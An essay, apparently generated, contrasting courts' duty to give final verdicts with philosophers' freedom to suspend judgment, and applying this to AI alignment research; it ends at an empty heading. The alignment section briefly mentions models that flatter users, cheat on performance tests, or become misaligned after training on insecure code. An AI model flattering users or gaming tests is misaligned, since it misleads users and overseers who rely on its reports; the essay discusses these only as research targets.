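# Forced Decision and Finality in Courts, Suspended Judgment in Philosophy, and AI Alignment Research

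## Why courts must decide and philosophers need not

When the available evidence does not settle a question, a philosopher can work on it for a lifetime and leave it open, but a court with a dispute properly before it has to give a verdict, which ordinarily stands even if it was wrong. This difference now matters in AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Some of the field's questions resemble philosophical ones because people can do little to check an answer except argue about it, yet companies and governments make decisions that depend on the answers.

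### A loan without proof

In a Roman lawsuit of the second century, the judge and the philosopher each did what one would expect of the other. Aulus Gellius, who was the judge, tells the story in *Noctes Atticae* (John Rolfe's translation, 1927). He was a young man of letters whom the magistrates had just put on the list of judges for private suits, and he prepared by looking for Greek and Latin books on a judge's duty. The books helped him with adjournments and other points of procedure, but not with hard cases.

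Then a man came before him claiming repayment of a loan. The claimant had no documents or witnesses and only weak arguments, but he was by all accounts honest and had led a blameless life. The defendant had a record of lying and fraud. He and his crowd of advocates loudly demanded that the claimant prove the loan in one of the usual ways, by a receipt, an account book, a signature, a sealed deed or a witness. If the claimant could not, they said, the court should dismiss the claim and convict him of bringing it maliciously. The defendant argued that the two men's characters were irrelevant because the suit was about money, not morals.

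Gellius had asked some friends, all experienced advocates, to advise him. They told him to acquit the defendant because nobody had shown that he received the money. Gellius could not bring himself to do it, so he adjourned the case and went to see the philosopher Favorinus. Favorinus listed several disputed questions about judging, such as whether a judge may use what he privately knows, but left them for another day. To decide the loan case, he cited an ancestral custom reported by Cato the Elder. When a case has no documents or witnesses, the judge asks which party is the better man, and if they are equally good or equally bad, he believes the defendant. Favorinus considered the claimant the better man, so he advised Gellius to believe him and condemn the defendant.

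He did not take this advice either. It seemed presumptuous, at his age, to condemn someone on character rather than on the evidence. But he still could not acquit, so he swore an oath that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*), which relieved him of the decision.

Both pieces of advice had weaknesses. The words of Cato that Gellius quotes cover only the tie, where the defendant wins, and Cato spoke them in court on behalf of a defendant. Thomas McGinn's *Communication and the Capability Problem in Roman Law* (2010) repeats an older scholar's remark that a rule from such a speech presumably suited the speaker's client, which makes it a doubtful guide for judges in general. The acquittal that the advocates recommended might well have exposed an honest man to prosecution for bringing a malicious suit, and some scholars think this risk influenced Gellius.

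McGinn explains why a Roman judge could think the law had not settled the case, even though the claimant had offered no real proof. The burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the matter is not proved, lay in principle on the claimant. But Roman judges had wide discretion over the standard of proof, which is how strongly a party must prove a claim before the court will act on it. Gellius could therefore count the claimant's good character as evidence, set it against the missing paperwork, and find the evidence too contradictory to make sense of. On this reading, he concluded that he could not tell who was right, rather than that the claimant had failed to prove the loan.

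McGinn tentatively dates the trial to the early to middle 150s and sees no sign that Gellius acted improperly. Roman law did not always tolerate such responses, however. An extortion statute of the late second century BC allowed heavy fines for jurors who kept voting *non liquet*, and modern legal systems rarely let a judge refuse to decide. McGinn counts the oath as a verdict from the Roman point of view, but grants that others might call it a failure to reach one. If a verdict is a committed answer to the question put, the others are right, because Gellius did not answer whether the defendant owed the money.

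Favorinus is the stranger of the two, because he was a sceptic. In another chapter Gellius has him tell a jurist that his school had made him "accustomed rather to inquire than to decide", and in a third Gellius credits him with ten books on the arguments of the Pyrrhonians, the followers of the Greek sceptic Pyrrho. Castelnérac and Hébrard (2021), in *Galien, Sur le meilleur enseignement*, translate an attack on him by the physician Galen, who says Favorinus held that the best teaching argues both sides of every question, and praised teachers who then let their pupils choose the truer one. They also quote Plutarch, his friend and teacher, advising him that it is "more philosophic to suspend judgment when the truth is obscure than to take sides". David Sick notes that scholars dispute which sceptical school Favorinus belonged to, but a ready answer about an undocumented loan seems out of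 character for a member of any of them.

Perhaps Favorinus was not being inconsistent. He gave a customary rule to a friend who had to act by the next hearing, and a person can follow or recommend such a rule without believing that the money was ever lent. This is conjecture, since Gellius does not say that Favorinus reasoned this way. But it fits the one difference between the loan case and the questions Favorinus argued on both sides for his pupils, which is that in the loan case two people were waiting for a result.

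### What a ruling does

The parties still had no ruling. McGinn thinks that the oath most likely did not end the case, that the magistrate would have appointed another judge if the claimant asked for one, and that the defendant probably won. If so, the case ended as the advocates had proposed on the first day, but later. Meanwhile the defendant kept the money, if there had been any. A judge who declines to rule leaves things as they are, which suits one party better than the other.

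A ruling can do three separate jobs, and the oath did none of them.

It can end the dispute, which is mostly why people go to court. To do that, a decision must be final, meaning that it stands even if it may be mistaken. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the American rule in *Lucky Brand Dungarees v. Marcel Fashions Group* (2020), a case between two clothing companies that had been suing each other over the word "Lucky" for nearly twenty years. Once a court has given judgment on a claim, the same parties may not bring that claim again, even with arguments they could have made the first time but did not. Lawyers call this claim preclusion. Under such a rule, a judgment against Gellius's claimant would have settled the matter of the loan permanently, even if he thought of a better argument a month later.

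A ruling can also settle facts between the parties for later lawsuits. Suppose the same two men went to court over a different transaction and the loan came up again. Under the American doctrine of issue preclusion, neither could reopen a point that the first court actually decided and needed to decide to reach its judgment. They would have to treat that point as settled when arguing the new case, but neither would have to believe the court had got it right. The claimant presumably remembered whether he had handed over the money, and the ruling would not require him to change his mind.

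A ruling can also set a rule for people outside the case. In Britain and the United States, later courts must follow the decisions of earlier ones. *Roman Law as a System* contrasts this with Rome, where courts had no such duty and nobody published the decisions anyway. Later cases are guided by the holding, the part of the ruling that was needed to decide the case. If an English court held today that a lender's good character can stand in for a receipt, borrowers and lenders with no connection to the case would have to take notice. Historians accept that a Roman judge's decision did not make law, so whatever Gellius decided about the loan would have applied only to the two parties. *Roman judges, case law, and principles of procedure* criticizes historians for largely ignoring a different question, whether Roman judges ever relied on one another's decisions in practice.

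A court can do one of the three jobs without doing the others. It can end a dispute on a procedural ground without fixing any facts about what happened, and a Roman judge could end one without making law. A court can also do none of the three in a way that looks more like a ruling than Gellius's oath. *Noctes Atticae* tells of a woman who confessed to poisoning her husband and son, both wicked men who seemed to have deserved the penalty. Dolabella, a Roman official, referred her case to the Areopagus, the ancient court at Athens, which heard it and ordered the woman and her accuser to come back in a hundred years.

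A philosopher who answers a question does none of the three jobs either, and nobody objects. The loan case raises the general question of whether a person's character is good evidence of what that person did on one occasion. If a philosopher publishes a book arguing that it is, critics can reply the next week or forty years later, even with an argument that was available the first time. No two people have to conduct their affairs as if the book were right, and later philosophers follow it only so far as it persuades them. A philosophical answer can be as committed as a court's, and so it can be a verdict, but it has no finality.

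That is part of why a philosopher need not answer. To suspend judgment is to consider a question and neither believe nor disbelieve an answer to it. Someone who has never heard of the loan has no belief about it either, but has not suspended judgment, because they have not considered the question. The ancient sceptics made suspending judgment a way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* says they called themselves both investigators and "those who suspend". They did not deny that knowledge could be found, and aimed to affirm nothing until they had it. Even calling a question unanswerable is a judgment about it. According to Gellius, the sceptics of Plato's Academy did in a way decide that nothing can be decided, while the Pyrrhonians would not grant even that.

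Judges differ from philosophers more in their position than in the kind of question they face. Gellius could have discussed the loan over dinner for years if he had not been the judge. Many philosophical questions, such as those about punishment or the treatment of animals, also affect people or animals who need an answer, but no one has appointed the philosopher to give one by a certain day.

### Research that nobody can check by experiment

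AI alignment has questions of this sort, and it also has deadlines. How much the deadlines matter depends on how well researchers can check their answers before they have to use them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research into three kinds on this basis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

Some work is judged by whether a number improves, which Carlsmith calls "number go up". The standard example is training a language model to predict internet text, where a single figure measures how far off the predictions are. Some alignment work is similar. For example, a researcher can try to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tests of its performance.

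In normal science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was good and what its result means. But experiments provide evidence against bad ideas, and other people can check mathematical proofs. Carlsmith puts biology, physics and mathematics in this category, along with a large part of alignment research. One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers trained models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too.

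Conceptual research has neither kind of support. People think about a question, argue and come to a view, but they have no answer to check it against. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Research belongs in this category because of how others can check it, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Forecasts about the distant future do count, because their true answers come too late for anyone who has to rely on the forecasts now.

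Conceptual alignment research is AI safety work that cannot be checked mainly by experiment or formal proof. Carlsmith's list includes attempts to define precisely what an agent is, proposals nobody can yet test for supervising AI systems, accounts of how an AI system might come to endanger people, and overall strategies for safety. It also includes Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that the problem is worth worrying about.

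The checks on this work are the weakest of the three because people have to check it with the same kind of thinking that produced it. If a new training method is useless, measured performance doesn't improve, whatever its inventor thinks. If an argument about the nature of agency is subtly wrong, only somebody else's thinking can expose the error, and that person may well share the assumption that misled the author. As evidence that this matters in practice, Carlsmith cites the wide and very long-lasting disagreements among philosophers and political thinkers, which physicists and biologists mostly don't have. He presents this as a rough and simplified picture, and the evidence deserves somewhat less weight because a question that acquires a good test stops being conceptual by his definition, which leaves the unresolved questions in the category. Some ideas about deceptive AI systems have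 already left it, since researchers can now run experiments on them. Carlsmith also grants that philosophers agree fairly well on which work is good, even where they disagree about what is true.

Physics offers a cleaner comparison because we can see what happened before and after the test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recalls that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. They were able people who had thought hard about it, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. If unaided judgment went wrong for that long in physics, we have little reason to trust it more in a field where no such experiment is coming.

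AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, and their clearest results so far come where the checks are strong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten kinds of failure, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the measurements are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in actual use.

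That last admission shows that even the most measurable work involves a conceptual question, because somebody has to judge how good the proxies are. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain that this judgment is unavoidable for advanced systems because a developer cannot safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead test its honesty or examine its internal workings, then decide how well the results predict its behaviour in such a setting. They must also combine many such results, which may all depend on the same mistaken assumption, into an overall assessment of how likely the new system is to be safe in a stated respect. Carlsmith, who is more hopeful than they are about automating alignment research, agrees that making such an assessment is partly conceptual work.

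If the assessment is good enough, the developer releases the system. An error in the assessment may come to light only after release, when the harm may already be done. A developer who finds the evidence unclear can hold the system back, but that is also a decision with its own drawbacks, and rivals may not do the same. The developer cannot swear an oath that hands the case to another judge. Someone will decide whether to release the system while the underlying conceptual questions are still open. They will also have to choose whether to press the researchers, and the AI systems that do a growing part of the research, for a verdict on those questions, or to accept "it is not clear" as an answer and work out what to do given that uncertainty.

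## How courts decide when the answer is unclear

A modern judge who is as unsure as Gellius was cannot get out of deciding by swearing an oath. The best-known rule on the subject is Article 4 of the French Civil Code, unchanged since Napoleon's time. The original text, reproduced in Criminocorpus's *Le Code civil* (2023), lets the state prosecute a judge for denial of justice if he refuses to judge on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. The next article forbids judges to lay down general rules, so a French judge who finds a gap in the law must fill it, but officially only for the parties in that case.

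Article 4 requires a decision but gives no method for reaching one. Courts have found several, and they treat doubt about the law differently from doubt about the facts.

### Whether a court may call the law unclear

International law has no civil code or parliament, and lawyers have long argued over whether its judges have the same duty to decide as French judges. In 1875 the Institut de Droit International, a learned society, resolved that arbitrators could not refuse to decide because they found the facts or the law unclear. *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited* (Morita, 2017) traces the debate from that resolution to the jurists who prepared the statute of the first permanent world court in 1920. Several of them worried that its judges would find no applicable law and decline to decide, declaring a *non liquet*, so they proposed letting the judges draw on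 "general principles of law" as well as treaties and custom.

Hersch Lauterpacht, then a judge of the International Court of Justice, and the legal scholar Julius Stone had the classic argument over *non liquet* in 1958 and 1959. Lauterpacht thought that international law prohibited it, on three grounds that Quane (2014) sets out in *Silence in International Law*. First, he argued that the general principles in the court's statute include the completeness of the legal order, meaning that judges can always develop a rule for a new situation from existing principles. Second, he pointed out that when no rule supports a claim, a court can find for the other side. Third, he cited the record of international courts and arbitrators, which had kept deciding cases even without a clear rule.

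Morita describes several such cases. In one, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State, and the arbitrators found no earlier international ruling on air pollution. They borrowed from U.S. Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states, and held that no country may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In another case, the American navy had cut a British company's telegraph cables at Manila during the war of 1898. Britain admitted that no rule required compensation but asked the tribunal to lay one down. The tribunal instead reasoned from the general law of sea warfare and found that the navy had done nothing unlawful.

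Stone accepted that no tribunal had squarely pronounced a *non liquet* in thousands of arbitrations over more than 150 years. But he did not accept that a rule therefore forbade it, because the practice had other explanations. He seems right, since states mostly go to arbitration when they want a dispute ended, and arbitrators who know that will try hard to end it, whether or not they think a *non liquet* is allowed.

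His more serious objection concerned judges' power to make law. When several existing principles could govern a new situation, the judge who picks one is making law, and a judge who may never decline to pick has to make law on whatever subject comes up. In a national system the legislature can correct the result, but no international body can do that without the consent of the states concerned. Lauterpacht answered that the states had consented by agreeing to let the court settle their dispute, so they could not complain that it had found a way to do so. Quane doubts that the prohibition exists and thinks courts have discretion to declare a *non liquet*, but also doubts that they will often need to. When the International Court considered Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2010, many states told it that international law did not address such declarations, but none asked it to declare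 a *non liquet*.

Lauterpacht's answer, that the claimant loses, works only when there is a claimant. In the North Sea cases of 1969, West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands jointly asked the court which rules governed the division of the seabed between them. No treaty or customary rule settled the question, and there was no defendant to win by default. The court told the three to negotiate a division on equitable principles. In 1997 it similarly left Hungary and Slovakia to agree on what to do about a dam project on the Danube. They could not agree, and Slovakia asked for another judgment the following year. Two decades later, Morita found that they still had no agreement and called the case a *non liquet* in fact if not in name.

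### The nuclear weapons opinion

The International Court came closest to an open *non liquet* in 1996, when it answered the UN General Assembly's question about whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations, 1996) summarises the reply and lists the votes by name.

Thirteen of the fourteen judges agreed to answer the question. All fourteen found that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and eleven found that no rule comprehensively prohibits them. All fourteen also found that any use would have to comply with the UN Charter, which limits force largely to self-defence, and with humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war and forbids causing soldiers unnecessary suffering.

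The court had difficulty putting these findings together. It thought that the use of nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but it did not think it knew enough to say that every use would break that law. It also gave weight to each state's right to survive and to the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years. It concluded that using or threatening to use the weapons would generally be unlawful. But it said that, given the law as it stood and the facts it had, it could not "conclude definitively" whether this would be so in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

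The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and it passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. The seven who voted against it disagreed with one another. Judge Guillaume thought that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if it had no other way to survive. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma had already voted against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition exists. Judge Oda had not wanted the court to reply at all. Judge Fleischhauer, who voted in favour, would have gone further and allowed the weapons as a last resort. Part of the uncertainty probably came from disagreement among the judges, since several had a definite answer to the question but no answer had a majority.

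Rosalyn Higgins also voted against. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996), she objects that the court rejected the argument that the question was too vague to answer, then failed to answer the central part of it. She thought the court might have reached an answer if it had applied the rules of humanitarian law to nuclear weapons one at a time. For example, a state may not attack a military target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Higgins reasoned that a weapon this terrible could pass the test only if the gain concerned a state's survival or sparing its people vast suffering, and only if nothing else could destroy the target.

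She also rejected the idea that a clash between legal principles excuses a court from deciding. International law is full of norms that seem to conflict when read separately, such as the ban on force and the right to use force in self-defence. A judge's job is to choose between them in a particular case and give reasons for the choice. She added that *non liquet* was no part of the court's case law. The court had sometimes declined to answer for reasons of propriety or procedure, but never because the law was deficient.

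The strongest defence of the court is that it was giving advice, not settling a dispute between states. The court itself drew this distinction, and it said at the outset that agreeing to reply did not guarantee a complete answer. Judge Vereshchetin, who voted for the paragraph, argued that a court asked to state the law should report any gap it finds and leave it unfilled. If one state had sued another over an actual nuclear strike, the judges could hardly have sent both away with this answer. On his view, the duty to turn broad principles into specific answers depends on whether somebody needs a dispute settled. Higgins thought the duty belonged to the judge's office and so applied to advice as well as disputes.

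The judges disagreed about what their non-answer meant. Guillaume reasoned that states remain free to act if the law gives no guidance, so the court had implicitly accepted nuclear deterrence as lawful. Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the paragraph, insisted that nobody should read it as allowing that conclusion. Quane sides with Bedjaoui on the general point, because a *non liquet* does not determine whether the conduct is lawful. But governments must still plan their defences in the meantime, and Guillaume's reading suits those that already have nuclear weapons.

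Scholars still disagree about whether this was a *non liquet*. Morita thinks it was, but attributes it to missing facts rather than missing law. Nobody had used the weapons in the circumstances the court imagined, so the judges could not weigh the harm they would do against a state's need for them. Higgins had anticipated something like this reading and rejected it, because the court cited the state of the law as well as the facts. The court's wording supports her, though a real case with a known target and known casualties would surely have been easier to decide.

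### When the law runs out

Guillaume's inference from the absence of a prohibition to freedom is a version of what legal theorists call a closure rule, which supplies an answer wherever the other rules give none. In its usual form, the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that every legal system has this rule automatically. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) reconstructs Raz's argument and rejects it.

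Raz distinguished three ways in which the law might fail to settle a case. Its wording may be vague, its rules may conflict, or it may contain nothing on the subject. He agreed that vagueness and conflict leave gaps where judges have discretion, but denied that silence ever leaves a gap. If one person claims a service from another and no law gives him a right to it, he has no right to it, and the judge must dismiss the claim.

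The argument turns on two statements about an act *p*. Write LR*p* for "the law gives a conclusive reason to do *p*", meaning a reason that settles what the law requires. Write L~R*p* for "the law settles that there is no such reason". Silence would leave a gap only if neither statement were true. But Raz held that they are linked:

~LR*p* ↔ L~R*p*

Whenever the law gives no conclusive reason to do something, it is settled that there is none. So if LR*p* is false, L~R*p* is true, and the two can never both be false. The law's silence therefore cannot leave a gap. Raz regarded this as true by the meaning of the words, without a legislature having to enact it.

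Navarro objects that something true by definition cannot decide a lawsuit. Suppose a woman sues to stop her neighbour flying a drone over her garden, in a country with no law that bears on drones. Flying the drone is "permitted" in Raz's sense, but this only means that nothing forbids it, and not flying it is permitted too. The judge cannot decide the lawsuit from these facts without a further rule, made by somebody with authority, that courts must dismiss claims the law does not support.

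Criminal courts commonly work under the principle that there is no crime without a law, and Article 19 of Argentina's constitution expressly permits what the law does not forbid. The rule is less clear in private law. Navarro quotes the legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who saw no reason to assume that a civil judge must refuse compensation whenever no rule had forbidden the wrong in advance.

Navarro's argument is logically stronger. Raz's conclusion may still be true of many real courts, but that is because their legal systems have adopted the rule he describes, and they could have adopted another. The choice of rule can matter a great deal, as it did in the *Lotus* case of 1927, when France and Turkey disputed whether Turkey could try a French national over his conduct on the high seas. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing the trial, while Turkey argued that it needed only the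 absence of a rule against it. The world court agreed with Turkey because restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Morita defends this default by noting that, under the opposite one, the first state to launch a satellite would have broken international law. Stone was less impressed with such defaults, because losing for lack of a rule leaves a claimant in much the same practical position as being told that the matter is not clear.

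Closure rules don't help when the law is vague or its rules conflict. The judge may then face equally strong arguments on both sides and still has to name a winner. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a ruling is justified only if the reason one side wins is also a reason for the other side to lose. In his example, a judge fails this test by sending a defendant to prison while conceding in the same opinion that an interpretation requiring the opposite result is equally valid. Dworkin thought judges could nearly always find a reason that passes the test. On his view, an apparent tie in law is like an apparent tie in a horse race, where better equipment might have shown a winner. A judge who thinks long and hard enough will come to see one side as slightly stronger.

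Miller, in *Permissive Justification* (2014), replies that this standard is too high. He argues that a reason is enough to justify an act if no competing reason defeats it, even if it does not defeat the competing reasons. A doctor may be able to give only one of several treatments, each with grave drawbacks and each supported by a good reason. If none of the reasons defeats the others, she is fully justified in choosing any of the treatments. Likewise, a judge can be fully justified in choosing either of two well-supported rulings.

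A judge has fewer ways to break a tie than most people, since a court cannot toss a coin or say that it prefers one party. Some legal theorists, including John Finnis and Timothy Endicott, add that the judge must write as if the law had favoured the winner from the start, out of respect for the loser's appeal to the law. Miller accepts that the law may sometimes require this. If so, a published judgment can sound much more certain than the reasons behind it justify, and a reader cannot tell from the tone whether the case was close.

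Dworkin's prisoner is still a hard case for Miller, because few people would accept a prison sentence that the law did not require. Many criminal courts avoid the problem with another default, reading unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. These courts are deciding which mistake is worse, as courts also do when they are unsure of the facts.

### When the facts are unclear

A judge may know the law of loans but not whether the defendant ever received the money. The burden of proof allows a decision anyway, because the judge has to decide only whether the claimant has shown that the defendant received it. If the evidence is thin or contradictory, the claimant loses, even though the judge still does not know what happened.

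The standard of proof sets how much the claimant has to show. In most civil cases in England and America, the claim has to be more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which courts rarely express as a probability. But a simple calculation shows why the two standards should differ, and roughly by how much.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the claim is true. The court can go wrong in two ways. If it finds for the claimant and the claim is false, the loss is L_wrong. If it refuses a claim that is true, the loss is L_miss. A correct decision costs nothing. Finding for the claimant then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_wrong, because 1 − *p* is the chance that the claim is false. Refusing has an expected loss of *p* × L_miss. The court does better to find for the claimant when

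(1 − *p*) × L_wrong < *p* × L_miss.

Adding *p* × L_wrong to both sides gives L_wrong < *p* × (L_wrong + L_miss), and so

***p* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).**

In a suit over money, making someone pay 1,000 pounds he does not owe is about as bad as denying someone 1,000 pounds he is owed. If the losses are equal, the threshold is one half, which matches the civil standard. When the evidence leaves the probability at exactly one half, the expected losses are also equal, and the court finds against the claimant because he bears the burden of proof.

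Criminal trials require stronger evidence because convicting an innocent person is usually thought much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Suppose the evidence makes a charge of theft 70 per cent likely to be true. In a civil claim for the value of the goods, where either error counts as one unit of loss, finding against the accused has an expected loss of 0.3 units and refusing the claim has one of 0.7, so the owner should win. In the criminal trial, where a wrongful conviction counts as ten units, convicting has an expected loss of 3 units and acquitting still has one of 0.7, so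 the court should acquit. Both courts can decide correctly on the same evidence without being certain whether the accused stole the goods.

The ratio in Blackstone's remark compares how bad the two errors are and does not predict how often courts will make them. If every defendant who came to trial were plainly guilty, a court with a threshold of 0.91 would convict them all and make neither error. Somebody also has to choose the losses used in the formula by deciding how bad each error is, as in writing a scoring rule for a language model. People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about those losses.

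Many legal scholars deny that standards of proof are probabilities. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in the 1970s. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, and the organisers can show that only 499 of them paid. They pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. With no other evidence, the probability that he did not pay is 501 in 1,000, just over one half. If a probability above one half were enough, he should lose, and so should every other spectator, including the 499 who paid. The organisers would collect a thousand ticket prices when they were owed 501. Hardly anyone thinks a court should allow this. These scholars conclude that a court needs evidence connecting this particular man with the wrong, however high the probability.

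A defender of the formula can say that the example leaves out much of what a court would consider. If the organisers could have kept ticket stubs or questioned the gatekeeper but bring only a head count, the judge has some reason to suspect that better evidence would have hurt their case, which lowers *p*. And if a head count were enough to win, organisers would have little reason to keep records, so finding for them would do more harm than the loss of one ticket's price. The problem cannot be simply that the evidence is statistical, because courts rely on DNA matches, whose force is also statistical.

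This reply works well for the rodeo as Cohen described it, but less well if nobody could have kept better records, since most people would still hesitate to make a randomly chosen spectator pay. Gellius was similarly reluctant to condemn a man for being the sort who would not repay a loan. So a standard of proof probably requires a certain kind of evidence as well as a certain strength. The objection doesn't affect the formula's main lesson, which is that a court should require more from the evidence when a wrong finding for the claimant would do more harm.

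A second difficulty arises when a claim has several parts. Suppose a claimant has to prove both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and the evidence makes each part independently 70 per cent likely. Each part meets the civil standard on its own, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which falls short. A court following the formula strictly would apply the threshold to the whole claim. Courts often apply it to each part separately instead, and can then reach a verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

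### Scotland's third verdict

Two verdicts are enough when there is a burden and a standard of proof, because the prosecution has either met the standard or it has not. Scottish criminal juries nevertheless had three for a very long time: guilty, not guilty and not proven. A "not proven" verdict was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty". It was not a *non liquet*, because the jury had decided what should happen to the accused. No statute ever defined the verdict, but it let juries acquit people without seeming to call them innocent.

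In principle, the extra verdict should not affect how many people are convicted. A juror should vote guilty if the evidence meets the standard of proof, regardless of how many acquittal verdicts are available. The Scottish Government commissioned a study in 2017 partly to find out whether people behave this way in practice. Its report, *Scottish jury research*, also covers the two other unusual features of Scottish juries, which had fifteen members rather than twelve and could convict by a simple majority of eight.

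The research company Ipsos MORI Scotland ran the study with academics from the universities of Glasgow and Warwick. It was the largest of its kind in the United Kingdom up to that time, with 64 mock juries and, by the Scottish Government's count, 969 participants. Each jury watched a film of a simulated rape or assault trial and then deliberated. Some juries could choose from three verdicts and others from two, so the researchers could compare how people judged the same evidence with and without the third option.

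*Scottish Jury Research findings released* (Victim Support Scotland, 2019) reports that removing the third verdict, "not proven", affected the outcome in finely balanced trials, as did changing the size of the jury and the majority it needed. Jurors were less inclined to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available. Evidently some who would have convicted if limited to guilty and not guilty chose "not proven" instead.

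A simulated trial cannot show which group was right, because the crime in the film never happened and there is no true answer to compare the verdicts with. Jurors with two verdicts may have convicted on evidence that fell short of the standard because "not guilty" sounded like a declaration of innocence that they did not want to make. Or jurors with three verdicts may have used "not proven" to avoid a conviction that the evidence justified. The mock jurors also knew that nobody would go to prison. The legal reform group JUSTICE Scotland found the research interesting but thought it no basis for reform. Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that the group wanted more systematic work first and worried about changing one feature of the system in isolation.

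The Scottish Parliament went ahead with abolishing the not proven verdict, and it also raised the majority needed to convict. The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* passed on 17 September 2025 and received Royal Assent on 30 October. The abolition took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026. On the same day, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the required majority rose from eight jurors in fifteen to two-thirds, which is ten. If the mock juries are a guide, removing the third verdict should produce more convictions and raising the majority should produce fewer. Nobody yet knows whether the two effects cancel out.

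The justice secretary, Angela Constance, argued for abolishing the not proven verdict mainly because it left complainers (the Scots law term for alleged victims) without clarity or closure and could leave a stigma on people who had been acquitted. She also said the verdict was widely misunderstood. The Law Society of Scotland, in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), had argued for keeping it as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. It pointed out that ten jurors out of fifteen is still far from the unanimity or near-unanimity required to convict in England and Wales.

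Both sides have a point, because the verdict had two effects. The public could infer from it how strong the jury thought the case was, which led to the stigma and confusion. It also seems to have made doubtful jurors readier to acquit, which is the protection the Law Society wanted to keep. A legislature can separate these effects, and the higher majority is an attempt to keep the protection without signaling how strong the case was. Mock trials give only limited evidence on whether requiring ten votes protects an innocent defendant as well as the old verdict did, but the same reforms make it easier for researchers to study how real juries deliberate.

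## What a final judgment closes and what it leaves open

A court can follow every rule about burdens and standards of proof and still reach the wrong result, and the losing side will often think it has. The loser's options then depend on claim preclusion and issue preclusion, whose details vary between countries. The American Law Institute collected the American rules in its *Restatement (Second) of Judgments* (1982), and they are easiest to see in an invented case.

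### Nora's oaks

Nora and Paul own neighbouring farms with a strip of woodland between them. Paul cuts down four oaks on the strip and breaks Nora's fence getting them out. Nora sues him for the value of the oaks. Paul replies that the strip is his. The judge finds that Nora owns it, because her family openly grazed cattle there for long enough to acquire it, and orders Paul to pay her 6,000 dollars.

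A month later Nora realises that she forgot to ask for the cost of the fence. Claim preclusion stops her from suing for it. A claim here covers everything that arose from the same connected events, whether or not she mentioned it, and Paul felled the oaks and broke the fence in one afternoon. Paul cannot sue to get his 6,000 dollars back either. He could appeal, but Nora keeps the money once the appeal fails or the time for it runs out.

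Two years later Paul cuts down two more oaks on the strip. This is a new event, so Nora can sue again. Paul has found an old survey map that puts the strip on his side of the boundary, but issue preclusion bars him from using it to argue that he owns the strip, because they disputed ownership in the first case, the judge decided it, and the order to pay depended on it. They can still argue about anything new, such as what the two oaks were worth.

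Suppose the first judge had remarked that Nora owned a well beyond the strip. The award for the oaks did not depend on the well, so Paul had little reason to contest the remark and can dispute it later. Or suppose Paul had lost the first case by default because he never appeared. He would still owe the 6,000 dollars, but most American courts would let him contest ownership of the strip in the second case, since nobody had argued about it in the first. A timber company that says it bought the strip from Paul's grandfather can sue them both and produce the map, because it took no part in the earlier case.

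The map might have helped Paul if he had found it sooner. In the federal courts, and in many states, the losing party can ask the judge to reopen a case because of new evidence, but usually only within a year, and only if they could not have found the evidence in time with reasonable care. Paul's map would probably fail that test because it was in his own attic.

Suppose the state's highest court later rules, in somebody else's case, that grazing cattle is not enough to acquire land. People in Nora's position will lose from then on, but Nora keeps her $6,000. Paul might be able to reopen the question of ownership the next time he cuts down an oak, because American courts sometimes let the parties reargue a point of law after the law has changed. But their first dispute is over, even though other courts can go on revising the rule that decided it.

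The Supreme Court enforced finality strictly in *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981). Seven sets of shoppers had sued some department stores for fixing prices, and a judge dismissed all seven suits on the ground that the law did not let ordinary shoppers sue. Five appealed, and the other two started again in a different court. While the appeals were waiting, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that shoppers could sue after all, and the five got their suits back. The other two did not, although the judge had made the same mistake in their cases, because they had let the judgments against them become final. The Court held that a mistake about the law was no reason to undo a final judgment.

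### Final decisions and correct ones

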